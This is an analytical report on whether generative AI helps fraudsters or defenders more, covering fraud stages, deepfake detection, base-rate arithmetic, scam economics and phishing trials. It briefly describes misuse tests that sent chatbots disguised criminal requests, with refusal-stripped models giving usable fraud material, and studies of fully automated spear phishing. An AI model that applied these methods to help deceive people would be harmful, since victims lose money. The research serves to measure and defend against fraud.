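# Measuring whether generative AI helps fraudsters or defenders more

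## How fraud works and where generative models enter it

Fraud is taking money or property by deception. Generative models, such as chatbots, image generators and speech synthesizers, are computer programs that learn patterns from large collections of text, images or sound and then produce new material of the same kind. Much of what a fraudster needs is material of this kind, such as a plausible email, a driver's license or a familiar voice on the phone, so the models can supply things that once took skill or time to make. Banks, payment companies and police can use the same models to read suspicious messages, train detectors or work through a backlog of cases. Whether fraudsters or defenders gain more depends on which part of a fraud is measured and who is able to measure it.

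### Kinds of fraud and kinds of fake

The basic distinction in payment fraud is who gave the instruction to pay. FedPayments Improvement's *FraudClassifier Model*, a scheme the US Federal Reserve Banks publish for sorting cases, starts with this distinction. In *unauthorized fraud*, a third party makes a payment without the account holder's consent. In *authorized fraud*, known in Britain as authorized push payment (APP) fraud, a fraudster tricks the account holder into making the payment. FedPayments Improvement's *Better Fraud Data. Better Defense* gives an example of each. Frank gets hold of Greg's banking password and wires Greg's money to himself, which is unauthorized. Joan falls for Fred on a dating site and wires him $10,000 to get him out of trouble, which is authorized because Joan sent it.

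The line between authorized and unauthorized fraud is not always clear. Criminals often talk cardholders into revealing a one-time passcode, then use it to approve purchases. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the British financial industry's trade body, counts these cases as unauthorized card fraud, even though a deceived customer made them possible. Account providers have told Open Banking (2026), which monitors UK payments that customers start through third-party apps, that newer scams blur the boundary further. A model that made fraudsters more persuasive could therefore raise either the authorized or the unauthorized total.

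A *voice clone* is synthetic speech that sounds like a particular person. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr explained in *Deepfakes and the AI Arms Race in Bank Cybersecurity* (2025) that a short recording of that person is enough to make one. The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) gives the standard example, a clip in the voice of a close relative who is in a crisis and needs money immediately.

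*Deepfake* is the wider word, for synthetic or altered audio, images or video that pass for a real person or event. It has no universally accepted definition, as the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body against money laundering, notes in its *Horizon Scan Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes*. The best-known case is that of the engineering firm Arup, where in 2024 an employee in Hong Kong joined a video meeting with a fake chief financial officer and transferred $25 million. (Even this sum is unstable. Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise*, put what is evidently the same theft at 25 million Hong Kong dollars, or $3.2 million, while citing a news story with $25 million in its headline. Ashraf (2026), in *Synthetic Trust Attacks*, gives HK$200 million, which agrees with the larger figure.)

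A *synthetic identity* is a false person made up from real and invented personal details. In another of the Federal Reserve scenarios, a man opens a deposit account under such an identity, receives a large deposit, wires money offshore and never uses the account again. Because he is the account's authorized user, the case falls into a third FraudClassifier category, in which the authorized party is the fraudster. Fraudsters used synthetic identities before generative AI and do not need it to create them, but they can use it to generate a matching face and identity documents.

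### From preparation to laundering

Researchers divide fraud into stages in different ways. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026), developed with police and policy experts at the UK's AI Security Institute, uses six stages at which a criminal might ask a chatbot for help: planning, intelligence gathering, falsification, engagement, evasion and scaling. Ashraf uses eight. For comparing attackers with defenders, it helps to treat payment and laundering as separate steps, since banks do much of their fraud prevention there. This gives six steps: preparation, contact, persuasion, passing an identity check, payment, and moving the money on. Many frauds skip a step or repeat the sequence.

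Preparation means choosing targets, collecting facts about them and making the props. The FBI lists AI-made props of nearly every sort, including fictitious social media profiles in bulk, text for sham investment sites and pictures of driver's licenses. Language models gave little usable advice in a test by Mai and colleagues, who sent fourteen of them series of twelve requests, some openly criminal and some disguised as innocent. Of the answers, 88.5% were refusals or too generic to use. Among models modified to remove refusals, 22.5% of answers contained ready-to-use material or better, compared with 5.6% across all models. The test covered only text, not voices or faces. Defenders see almost nothing of this step as it happens, but they can use generative models to produce artificial cases of fraud and train detectors on them without exposing real customers' records.

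The fraudster then contacts potential victims by text message, phone call, advertisement or dating profile. UK Finance reports that 66% of APP cases begin online and another 17% over telecoms networks. Language models let fraudsters write faster, and in languages they do not speak, without the mistakes that used to give them away. Volume matters because, as Barr describes, a fraudster can try many people at low cost and needs only a few successes, whereas a single failure is very expensive for a bank. Defenders can use language models to check messages for signs of a scam. Some improvements in defence are unrelated to AI. UK Finance credits shared intelligence with a 30% rise in the detection of fraudulent advertisements in a trial with one major platform.

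Persuading a victim may take ten minutes or six months. A chatbot could court many people at once, a cloned voice can create panic, and the FBI describes criminals making videos to "prove" that an online contact is real. Defenders have little access to the conversation because it happens on the victim's phone, and the bank usually hears of it afterwards. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) proposes monitoring the conversation for unverified claims of authority, departures from normal procedure and mounting pressure, though it does not show that people or models can label these signs reliably. More importantly, it distinguishes detecting a fake from preventing a fraud. A correct warning may come too late, or the victim may ignore it, as UK Finance expects in investment scams, where customers who believe in the payee are likely to pay anyway. Fraud can also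 be prevented without a detector. When a caller imitated the voice of Ferrari's chief executive, including his southern Italian accent, the executive who took the call stopped the fraud by asking a question that only the real chief executive could answer.

Fraudsters usually have to get past a bank's identity check at some point, whether to log in, persuade a call center agent or open an account. Deepfake faces, cloned voices and forged documents are all meant to defeat these checks. In an authorized scam, the victim passes her own bank's check as herself, so the false identity tends to be on the account that receives the money. Banks respond with document analysis, software that looks for signs of synthetic media, and "liveness" checks, which test whether a living person is in front of the camera. FATF warns that detection techniques can quickly become obsolete.

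Deception leads to a loss when the payment is made. Barr says a bank can intervene by confirming who is sending the money and by looking closely at who is receiving it. Jagtiani and colleagues describe a Mastercard system that scores a payment before the money moves, so that the sending bank can pause or block it. Generative models seem less useful to either side at this stage. A fraudster can use one to forge an invoice. FedPayments Improvement's *Transforming Fraud Detection with Generative AI* also raises the possibility of schemes that imitate normal transactions to evade scoring, but it cites no actual case. A defender can use a model to explain to an analyst, in plain language, why a payment looks odd.

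Finally, fraudsters have to move the money before anyone freezes it. They often use a *mule account*, a bank account that criminals use to receive, forward or withdraw stolen funds. According to FATF's *Cyber-Enabled Fraud* (2026), many schemes plan these transfers from the outset, buying ready-made accounts and quickly converting the money into cryptocurrency. New accounts need new identities, so fraudsters have to get past identity checks again. In one securities fraud FATF describes, the perpetrators used deepfakes to authenticate the cryptocurrency wallets that received the proceeds. Investigators trace the links between accounts mostly with older tools, and a language model can condense the case file for them.

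### Two things called AI

FedPayments Improvement describes how bank defenses developed from fixed rules, which work like a checklist, to *predictive models*, which learn from past transactions which new ones look risky, and then to graph analytics, which map the relationships between people and accounts. A predictive model scores how likely a payment is to be fraudulent, but unlike a generative model, it doesn't write text or imitate people. Banks were using predictive models well before generative ones became widely available.

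Predictive and generative models are both called AI, and many claims that "AI" helps defenders are about predictive models. For example, FATF reports that banks and financial intelligence units use machine learning to find anomalies in transaction data, which is prediction. The Mastercard system also appears to be predictive. If either reduced losses, that would not be evidence that *generative* AI helps defenders, because the same tools could exist without generative models.

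Some defenses involve both predictive and generative models. A deepfake detector is a predictive tool because it takes in media and outputs a score, but few people would need one without generative models, so at best it offsets an advantage those models gave fraudsters. A generative model may also improve a predictive one by producing artificial fraud cases. The useful test is what the defender could have done without generative models, but published material seldom includes enough information to apply it. The FedPayments Improvement article lists many generative uses, from risk scoring to case summaries, but describes them almost entirely in terms of what the models "can" or "may" do and reports no measured effect on fraud.

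### Why a 99% accurate detector raises mostly false alarms

A detector's *detection rate* is the share of fraudulent items that it flags, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of genuine items that it wrongly flags. Whoever runs the detector must choose how suspicious an item has to look before it is flagged, and lowering that threshold tends to raise both rates. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026) is a vendor's paper about its own success, so its ranking deserves caution, but its figures for rival products illustrate this trade-off. At their default settings, one voice detector flagged only 1.0% of real speech but missed 23.1% of synthetic speech, while another missed only 3.6% of synthetic speech but flagged 53.7% of real speech.

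Now suppose a bank handles a million payments, of which one in a thousand is fraudulent, and its detector is "99% accurate" in the sense that it catches 99% of frauds and clears 99% of genuine payments. It catches 990 of the 1,000 frauds. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 genuine payments, which makes 9,990 false alarms. Only 9% of its alerts are right. (Plain accuracy is an even worse guide: a program that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate here.)

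One in a thousand is higher than the reported rates of payment fraud. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, from the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, puts reported fraud in the second half of 2024 at about 0.014% of card payments and 0.003% of credit transfers, by number. At those rates, the same imaginary detector would perform as follows.

| Share of payments that are fraudulent | Frauds per million | Frauds caught | False alarms | Alerts that are right |
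|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (round number) | 1,000 | 990 | 9,990 | 9.0% |
| 0.014% (EU card payments) | 140 | 139 | 9,999 | 1.4% |
| 0.003% (EU credit transfers) | 30 | 30 | 10,000 | 0.3% |

The general formula, as in *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images, is

share of alerts that are right = pD / (pD + (1 − p)F),

where p is the share of items that are fraudulent, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate. When p is tiny, F decides nearly everything. In the one-in-a-thousand example, perfecting the detection rate would catch ten more frauds and leave the false alarms where they were. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would leave 999 false alarms, and about half of all alerts would be right.

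Such a detector can still be useful. Ho and colleagues point out that the tolerable number of false alarms depends on how disruptive each one is, and phoning a customer back before a large transfer is much less disruptive than cutting off everyday calls. They add that checking only high-value decisions can raise the share of real attacks among the items checked. But staff have to review the alerts. Jagtiani and colleagues imagine a regional bank with 800 alerts a day, about 90% of them false. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them takes 200 staff hours a day, about 180 of them spent on false alarms. A generative model could plausibly help by grouping and summarizing the alerts a predictive model raises. In their hypothetical, this halves the number needing manual review and cuts the time for each to nine minutes.

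### Who can see which steps

| Who holds data | Steps they can see | What they usually miss |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | Contact, persuasion, their own payment | Preparation; whether a voice or text was synthetic; where the money went |
| Police | What victims report, plus devices and accounts in cases they investigate | Frauds that nobody reports |
| Banks | Identity checks, payment, the first onward transfers | The conversation that led to the payment |
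| Card networks | Card payments across many banks | Contact and persuasion |
| Identity-check firms | The identity check | What the customer later did with the account |
| AI developers | Requests to models on their own servers, mostly for the first three steps | Whether anyone lost money |

Victims are the main witnesses to how fraudsters persuade people, but they see only part of the fraud. In *Understanding Scam Trends and Rail Paths from Reddit Self-Disclosure Narratives*, Zhang, Bottarelli and colleagues (2026) examined 1,800 posts about scams. In 85.7% of the cases, the scam involved more than one of four elements (identity details, communication, online platform, payment). In 26.2%, the starting point was unknown, as when someone's account is taken over and they cannot tell how. The researchers chose posts from which they could reconstruct what happened, so ordinary complaints are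 presumably less complete.

Police reports have these gaps too. The FBI's warning about generative AI ends with a list of what victims should include in a complaint: who contacted them, how, and where the money went. The list does not include whether AI was used, and a victim who never suspected a voice clone has no reason to mention one. Mai and colleagues found that incident reports rarely specify which model a criminal used.

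Bank data record losses more reliably but contain less detail about how the fraud was carried out. UK Finance counts a case only where a loss occurred, and it counts cards or accounts rather than people, so one person with two defrauded cards makes two cases. Payment firms in the EU report fraud to national authorities, which pass on totals to the EBA and ECB. Both systems classify fraud by how the payment came about and have no category for the software the fraudster used. An AI developer may have a transcript of someone drafting a romance scam script but never learn whether anybody paid, while the bank that handled the payment has no transcript. If the fraudster used an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, the developer has no transcript either.

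## What it would mean for one side to gain more

Even if banks, police and AI developers pooled all their data, they would still have to decide what counts as gaining more. Military theorists have long faced a similar problem with the *offense-defense balance*, loosely, how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to defend. Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* defines it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. In fraud, money takes the place of territory. Which side gains more depends on how generative AI changes what fraudsters can take relative to what defenders can stop, compared with a world without it.

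### When both sides do more

Generative models make some kinds of work easier for everyone, so fraudsters and defenders may both do much more of it. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens in conflicts where both sides increase their efforts. It models the expected success of an attack as a function F(A, D) of the attacker's investment A and the defender's investment D. As both investments grow, the ratio of A to D that the attacker needs for a given level of success can change, and so can the attacker's success at a given ratio.

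Their simplest example is a race to find flaws in software. A program has N flaws, the two sides find A and D of them at random, and the attacker can use only the ones the defender has missed. The expected number of usable flaws is

A × (N − D) / N.

When both sides increase their effort equally, the attacker gains at first and the defender later. With ten flaws, the attacker can expect 0.9 usable flaws when each side finds one, 2.5 when each finds five, 0.9 when each finds nine, and none when both find all ten. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this pattern follows under four conditions. First, an attack on a fully defended point must fail. Second, a defender who puts in enough effort must be able to defend every point fully. Third, with less effort, some points must remain open to attack. Fourth, the attack as a whole must fail if it fails at every point, and achieve something if it succeeds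 at any point.

Missile defense probably breaks the second condition. Suppose A missiles face D interceptors, shared out evenly, and each interceptor has a probability P of destroying its missile. The number that get through is then

A × (1 − P)^(D/A).

If a defender fires 200 interceptors at 100 missiles, two at each, and each interceptor works half the time, 25 missiles get through. With 1,000 missiles and 2,000 interceptors, 250 get through. The defender stops 75% of the missiles both times, but the second attack does ten times as much damage.

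Garfinkel and Dafoe leave phishing and other manipulation of people to future work. Persuasion looks more like missile defense than like the software race, because each warning works only with some probability and scammers won't run out of stories. Someone who has learned to distrust calls from "the tax office" may still believe a scammer posing as a lover. If generative AI multiplied both scams and warnings by ten, ten times as many people might pay.

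Payment is closer to the software case because a bank can run every outgoing transfer through the same scoring system. However, Garfinkel and Dafoe count an attack as covered only if it is defeated, and false alarms would limit a bank long before computing costs did. The later part of the curve, which favors defenders, is therefore plausible for payments and identity checks but much less plausible for persuasion.

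Two complications could shift this in opposite directions. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that automated tools may lead both sides to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. A bank might benefit in the same way if it trains its detectors on scams written by the models fraudsters use. But new technology can also change the function F. Voice cloning makes each call more convincing and also makes more calls possible, and a theory of scale alone covers only the increase in calls.

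### Weaknesses that nobody can patch

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines when publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. Attackers gain most when they can use the research but could not have discovered it themselves. Defenders gain if publication leads to a remedy that works and spreads cheaply. Software flaws often meet this test, since a company can write a patch within weeks and send it to users over the internet. Flaws in mechanical locks have no such remedy. When a researcher showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary one, the only full fix was to replace the master-key system.

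Shevlane and Dafoe argue that misuse of AI tends to resemble the locks, because AI can imitate people and so exploit ordinary social habits. Their example is a fraud in which criminals faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone. Recognizing people by their voices is useful, and nobody can send out an update that removes the habit. Detectors help only partly. Attackers can train their systems to evade them, and checking calls for synthetic speech could require surveillance of everybody's conversations. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, leaving aside the other benefits of open research. (For the release of a model, the corresponding question is its marginal risk.)

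Persuasion is hard to defend against, but defenders do not have to fix the weakness it exploits. A bank can change the payment screen for all its customers at once, even though it cannot stop them from trusting familiar voices. British banks did this with Confirmation of Payee, which checks the name on the receiving account before the customer pays. By the middle of 2020, six banking groups covering about 90% of bank transfers had introduced it, according to Electronic Payments International. This kind of change is nearly as centralized as a software update, but less reliable because customers can ignore a mismatch.

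Publication also helps some defenders more than others, depending on what they already know. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that large technology companies could often discover the relevant research themselves, so publication adds little to their defenses. The same is presumably true of the biggest banks and card networks. A small bank has more to gain from open tools, if it has the staff to use them.

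### Which victims are worth pursuing

Fraud for money has an advantage over war as a subject for theory, which is that one can write the attacker's aim as a sum:

profit = contacts × response rate × share not intercepted × average take − costs.

The response rate is the share of people contacted who try to pay. Suppose a fraudster sends a million messages, one recipient in 10,000 tries to pay, banks stop half the payments, and the average take is £2,000. The fraudster makes £100,000 before costs. Because the terms multiply, a model that doubled both the number of contacts and the response rate would quadruple the revenue if nothing else changed.

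The costs are less simple. Sending another message costs almost nothing, but somebody has to talk to the people who reply. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, built a theory on this difference. Let d be the share of targets who would eventually pay, G the net gain from one who does, and C the cost of pursuing one who does not. Pursuing everybody is profitable only if

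d > C / (G + C).

If 1% of targets would pay, a scammer can profit from approaching everyone only if the gain from each payer is more than 99 times the cost of a wasted attempt. Otherwise the scammer must be selective, which is difficult because gullibility is hard to observe.

In "Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?", Herley argues that an absurd email filters out people who are unlikely to pay. In one online catalog of scam emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named another West African country. Most readers laugh and delete the message, which spares the scammer weeks of correspondence with people who would have backed out before paying. A more believable email would attract more replies and would even defraud more people, but it would make less profit.

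Selectivity also protects people who would have paid. In one of Herley's examples, a successful attack gains nine times what a failed one costs. When one person in ten is a potential victim, the most profitable strategy defrauds 8.18% of the population. When only one in a hundred is, it defrauds 0.34%. There are ten times fewer potential victims, but about 24 times fewer people are defrauded, because pursuing the less obvious victims is no longer profitable.

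Cheap automated conversation weakens this protection. In a hypothetical scam that gains $2,000 from each victim and spends $20 on each wasted conversation, pursuing everyone who replies pays only if more than one in 101 would send money. If a chatbot cuts the cost to 20 cents, the threshold falls to one in 10,001. Skeptical people become worth pursuing, and the scammer has less reason to put them off with an absurd story. Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Phishing* applies Herley's theory this way, arguing that the work of persuasion limits human-run scams more than the number of replies does. Some evidence suggests that chatbots can do this work. WIRED (2026) reported an experiment with 22 unwitting participants in which chatbots were, by some measures, better than human operators at building trust over a week.

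Lower costs also make it easier to survive a run of failures. Herley imagines a scammer with $10,000 who spends $20 on each attempt and succeeds once in a thousand attempts. The scammer has a 60% chance of running out of money before finding a victim. At 20 cents an attempt, the same budget pays for 50,000 attempts, and the chance of finding no victim is practically zero.

But a fraudster still has to collect the money. In a later article, *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Herley argues that recruiting money mules is the bottleneck in the theft of bank passwords, because each mule can handle only one or two transfers before banks start reversing them. Payments that victims make themselves may be harder to reverse, but they also need a receiving account. If such accounts are scarce, finding more people willing to pay may add little to a scammer's income. Herley's theory therefore gives a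 stronger reason to expect a change in who loses money than any particular rise in total losses.

It also suggests a defense: mixing fake prospects in with the real ones. In one of Herley's calculations, diluting potential victims from one in 100,000 to one in a million cuts the number successfully attacked by a factor of 3,500. Chatbots make this defense less effective, since a scammer loses little when a chatbot talks to a decoy. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) models a contest between AI scammers and AI decoys. The main danger to a scammer there is trusting a decoy and revealing a mule account, which the defender can report; wasted time matters less. In the paper's simulations, scamming becomes unprofitable once decoys exceed a certain share of targets, and if both sides improve at the same pace, the defender comes out ahead under the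 baseline settings. That result depends on accounts being costly to replace and on decoys staying convincing until the scammer asks for payment.

### Why losses can rise when interception improves

The defender's side has a shorter formula:

loss = attempted value × (1 − interception rate).

It is the same money as the fraudster's revenue, before any recovery or refund. The two invented cases below both start with a country facing £100 million of attempted fraud, but have different outcomes.

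| Case | Attempted value | Interception rate | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | £100m | 60% | £40m |
| Better interception, many more attempts | £200m | 70% | £60m |
| Worse interception, fewer attempts | £60m | 55% | £27m |

In the second row, customers lose 50% more even though banks stop £140 million, up from £60 million, and raise their interception rate from 60% to 70%. The higher rate cuts the share that gets through by a quarter, from 40% to 30%, so attempts have to grow by only a third to cancel the improvement. In the third row, losses fall by about a third although the defenses have become worse, perhaps because the fraudsters have moved to another country.

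The two terms also influence each other. Better interception makes each attempt less profitable, which may lead some fraudsters to give up and others to try more often. Retries can make the interception rate nearly meaningless. If a fraudster submits a £1,000 payment three times and the bank blocks only the first two, the attempted total is £3,000 and the interception rate is 67%, but the customer loses the same £1,000 as if the first payment had gone through.

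### Choosing a measure

| Measure | Main use | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | The scale of harm | It changes with population, prices and people's willingness to report |
| Loss per pound or dollar transacted | The risk attached to a typical payment | It falls when genuine payments grow, even if victims lose as much as before |
| Interception rate | How well defenders stop the attempts they see | It leaves out the number of attempts, and retries inflate it |
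| Fraudster's cost per success | How hard it is to make a living from fraud | Outsiders can rarely observe it |
| Defender's cost | The burden on firms and honest customers | Delays and needless refusals have no obvious price |

The fraudster's cost per success is the measure closest to what military theorists mean by the balance. Barr wants policy to change it too, by making attacks more expensive and defense cheaper. Criminals do not publish their finances, but prices on their markets hint at them. Herley cites anecdotal reports that stolen bank credentials sell for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account, and takes this as a sign of how hard it is to get the money out. If generative AI were making fraud easier at every step, some of these prices would probably move, although a change in demand could move them too.

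Defenders' costs are easy to forget because they do not appear in loss figures. They include staff time spent on false alarms, genuine payments that are delayed or blocked, and, as Barr notes, the rigorous testing that companies must do before they can use a new defense. A British example suggests how large these costs can be. Since October 2024, payment firms have had to reimburse eligible victims of APP fraud, with the sending and receiving firms sharing the liability. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2026), the regulator published an evaluation in July 2026 in which the consultancy Frontier Economics found that the country's APP policies had brought net benefits in their first year. The Payment Systems Regulator reports an estimated £73 million annual reduction in APP losses due to the reimbursement policy. But Frontier Economics' *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer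 protection* puts the added cost to payment firms at £44 million to £56 million a year, for work such as fraud prevention, claims handling and reporting.

Losses before refunds are the better measure of whether fraudsters or defenders are gaining, because refunds move a loss from the customer to the bank without changing the fraudster's income. The reimbursement rate for all claims rose from 54% to 65% under the new policy, so customers' net losses could have fallen even if fraudsters had taken just as much.

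No single number in the table is enough to show which side gained more. The most defensible summary is the sum of total loss before refunds and the cost of defense, compared with what that sum would have been without generative AI. The interception rate and the fraudster's costs can then help explain why the sum changed.

### Fraud without generative AI

Nobody can observe what fraud losses would be if neither side had generative AI, or if only one side did. Suppose annual losses would be £100 million if neither side had it, £160 million if only fraudsters did, £80 million if only defenders did, and £120 million if both did. Only the last figure can be observed. Banks could correctly say that their generative tools save £40 million a year, since losses would be £160 million without them. It would also be true that generative AI had raised annual losses by £20 million, from the £100 million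 expected if neither side had it. Because these statements use different comparisons, a claim about which side is winning is unclear unless it specifies the comparison.

Regulators construct imaginary baselines of this kind when they assess a new rule. In the cost-benefit analysis for mandatory reimbursement in *Fighting authorised push payment fraud* (2023), the Payment Systems Regulator assumed that without the rule, firms would go on preventing some fraud and refunding some victims, and that other measures already on the way, such as wider name checks, would take effect as planned. Changing any of these assumptions would change the estimated benefit. A baseline is harder to construct for generative AI than for a rule with a starting date and a list of firms it applies to, because the technology reached fraudsters and banks gradually and hardly anyone recorded when.

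The simplest stand-in for the missing world is the past. Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, compared weekly reports of online abuse before and after November 30, 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public. They fitted the equation

reports = β0 + β1 × time + β2 × after release + β3 × time since release + error,

in which β2 is a sudden jump and β3 a change in the trend. Their first dataset came from AbuseIPDB, where system administrators report internet addresses involved in hacking, spam and other abuse. It showed a jump of about 1.12 million reported addresses a week. The second came from Chainabuse, which collects reports of cryptocurrency scams, and showed a jump of 722 reports a week, followed by faster growth.

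Attributing these jumps to ChatGPT means assuming that the old trend would otherwise have continued and that nothing else changed at about the same time. Neither assumption is safe. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed earlier that month. Luu and Samuel controlled for the price of bitcoin, but they had no comparison series that ChatGPT could not have affected. They acknowledge that one would strengthen the method. Criminals would also have needed time to learn to use ChatGPT, so an immediate jump is odd. AbuseIPDB covers far more than fraud, and reports to either site can rise because more people use the site.

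The AbuseIPDB jump may not have lasted, either. Luu and Samuel describe the later decline, of 16,670 a week, as trivial beside the initial rise. But the decline is a change in the trend, so after 48 weeks it adds up to about 800,000 reported addresses a week, which is most of the jump. It was not statistically significant, so it is unclear how much of the increase remained. ChatGPT's release date is also an imprecise boundary. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of an underground fraud forum, found AI-related terms there as early as April 2018. In one category, 58 of 286 matches came from before ChatGPT.

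A better design would compare fraud that generative AI should affect strongly with fraud it should barely affect. For example, many fraudsters could already write passable English in 2021, but few could write Finnish, so a model that writes both should have helped them more in Finland. If losses rose from £10 million to £16 million in the more exposed group and from £10 million to £12 million in the other, the estimated effect would be £4 million. This assumes that losses in both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The assumption fails if Finland also introduced faster payments that year, or if fraudsters switched from English-speaking victims to Finnish ones, which would lower losses in one group while raising them in the other. An unexposed group is also hard to find, since models can help with nearly every kind of deception. No published study appears to have used this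 design to estimate the effect of generative AI on fraud losses.

Defenses are easier to study than attacks, because someone decides when to introduce them. If a defense reaches some firms before others, the firms still waiting show roughly what would have happened without it. Confirmation of Payee spread this way, from the six large groups to hundreds of smaller firms. According to the Payment Systems Regulator, it eventually covered over 99% of transactions on Faster Payments and CHAPS, two British bank-transfer systems. The comparison is fair only if the order of adoption is unrelated to how fraud was already changing at each firm, and if fraud does not move from the protected firms to the others.

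The second condition looks doubtful. The Payments Association's *A year of liability* describes fraudsters moving payments into smaller institutions because they know larger banks are better protected. For example, two banks might each lose £10 million a year. If one adopts a new defense, its losses might fall to £6 million while £3 million of the fraud moves to the other bank, whose losses rise to £13 million. Comparing the two banks would suggest that the defense prevented £7 million in losses, but total losses would have fallen by only £1 million.

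The reimbursement rule took effect for all the firms it covered at once, so there was no waiting group of this kind. Frontier Economics found that fraud fell most at the firms where it had been highest. This fits the idea that the rule gave them a reason to improve, but firms with an unusually bad year tend to do better the next year anyway. The rule also complicates research on AI, because anyone who compares British losses before and after late 2024 has to separate the rule's effect from any effect of generative models in the same months.

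A bank could avoid the problem of timing by choosing at random which customers get a new defense, such as a warning that a language model writes for each suspicious payment. The trial would have to be very large. About 30 in a million European credit transfers are fraudulent. If the defense prevented a fifth of these frauds, a trial with a million transfers in each group might find 30 frauds without the defense and 24 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Testing only high-risk payments would allow a smaller trial, but the result would apply only to those payments. Even with random assignment, fraudsters could turn to unprotected customers.

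Decoy accounts record scams directly, without depending on victims to report them. SC Media describes a project by the company BeeSafe AI in which invented people with social media profiles held over 1,000 conversations with scammers, lasting seven or eight days on average. If researchers kept a fixed set of decoys running for years, they could see whether approaches became more frequent or more fluent, and they could vary a decoy's age or language at random to see whom scammers prefer. Decoys never lose money, so researchers can use them to measure attempts and tactics but not losses. The results are also representative only if scammers treat decoys like anyone else. Satyam and colleagues expect scammers to screen for decoys and drop the suspicious ones. If the scammers with the best AI tools are also the best at screening, the recorded conversations will underrepresent the fraud that researchers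 most want to count.

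## Experiments on how much generative models help deceive people

Controlled experiments can measure how many people respond and what each attempt costs, which are two terms of the fraudster's profit formula. Researchers have sent fake phishing emails to volunteers and university staff, had chatbots befriend people who thought they were talking to a human, and played cloned voices to listeners. These experiments need a comparison group, because an AI-written email that fools one person in ten helps a fraudster only if the email he would otherwise have sent fools fewer people or costs more to write.

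### Phishing emails

A phishing email tries to get its recipient to open a harmful link or give away information. *Spear phishing* is personalized, which used to require somebody to research each target. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested whether AI could do that work. They recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, who expected targeted marketing emails, and randomly divided them into four groups. In the control group, which received an email adapted from ordinary spam, 12% clicked the link. The rate was 54% both for an email written by human experts and for emails from a fully automated system that searched the web for each person, compiled a profile and wrote a matching email. When a person checked the system's work and sometimes corrected it, the rate was 56%.

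The equal scores do not quite mean that AI matched the experts at the same task. The experts wrote a single email for their whole group, an invitation to join interdisciplinary research projects, while the AI tailored each message to its recipient. With about 25 people per group, a tie is also compatible with a true difference of more than 25 percentage points in either direction. The result on cost is clearer. Researching and writing an email by hand took about 34 minutes per target, although the researchers timed only four. The automated system needed no human time and cost about four cents per email. (The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), reports the same 101 participants, so it is not a second trial.)

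AI had done worse a year earlier. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), a trial with 112 participants, 30–44% clicked on emails written by the language model GPT-4, compared with 69–79% for emails written by people following a set method of persuasion and 19–28% for ordinary phishing emails. Heiding and colleagues take the later tie between AI and human emails as a sign of how fast AI improved. That is partly right, but the gap also closed because the click rate for human emails was 15 to 25 percentage points lower in the second trial.

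The largest follow-up had much less favorable results for the AI. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent one email to each of 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its regular security training. To write the personalized AI emails, they entered each person's address into a search engine, had small open-weight models summarize the first five results, and had another such model write the message.

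| Email | Sent | Delivered | Clicked | Clicks per delivered email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized by AI | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalized by a researcher | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

(The paper gives 10.0% for the first row because it divides by emails sent there and by emails delivered in the other rows.)

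Whether AI or a person wrote the generic emails made no real difference. This fits *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier trial among about 9,000 people at a large university, which Czybik and colleagues summarize as showing that AI emails can match human ones. AI therefore seems to add personalization that costs almost nothing, rather than better prose.

The effect of personalization is less certain than the table suggests. Czybik and colleagues report that it almost tripled the click rate. But only people with information about them online could receive a personalized email, while most of the generic emails went to people without any, and the two groups do not click equally often. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 randomly chosen people who did have information online. About 7% of those who received the AI-written version clicked, compared with about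 5% for the human-written one. Among comparable people, then, personalization by AI multiplied clicks by roughly 1.5 to 2. This estimate is rough because only 300 of these people received each generic version.

The human researcher, an expert on phishing, got more than twice the click rate of the AI with the same information. The comparison is fair because the human-written emails went to a random selection of the people with public information, but with 99 recipients the researcher's true click rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 34%. The researcher spent seven minutes on each email, so a fraudster working this way would need about half an hour per click, while the AI emails, at three cents each, cost about 30 cents per click. Writing the email by hand is therefore still the better method for a criminal who wants one particular executive, but not for one who wants any hundred employees.

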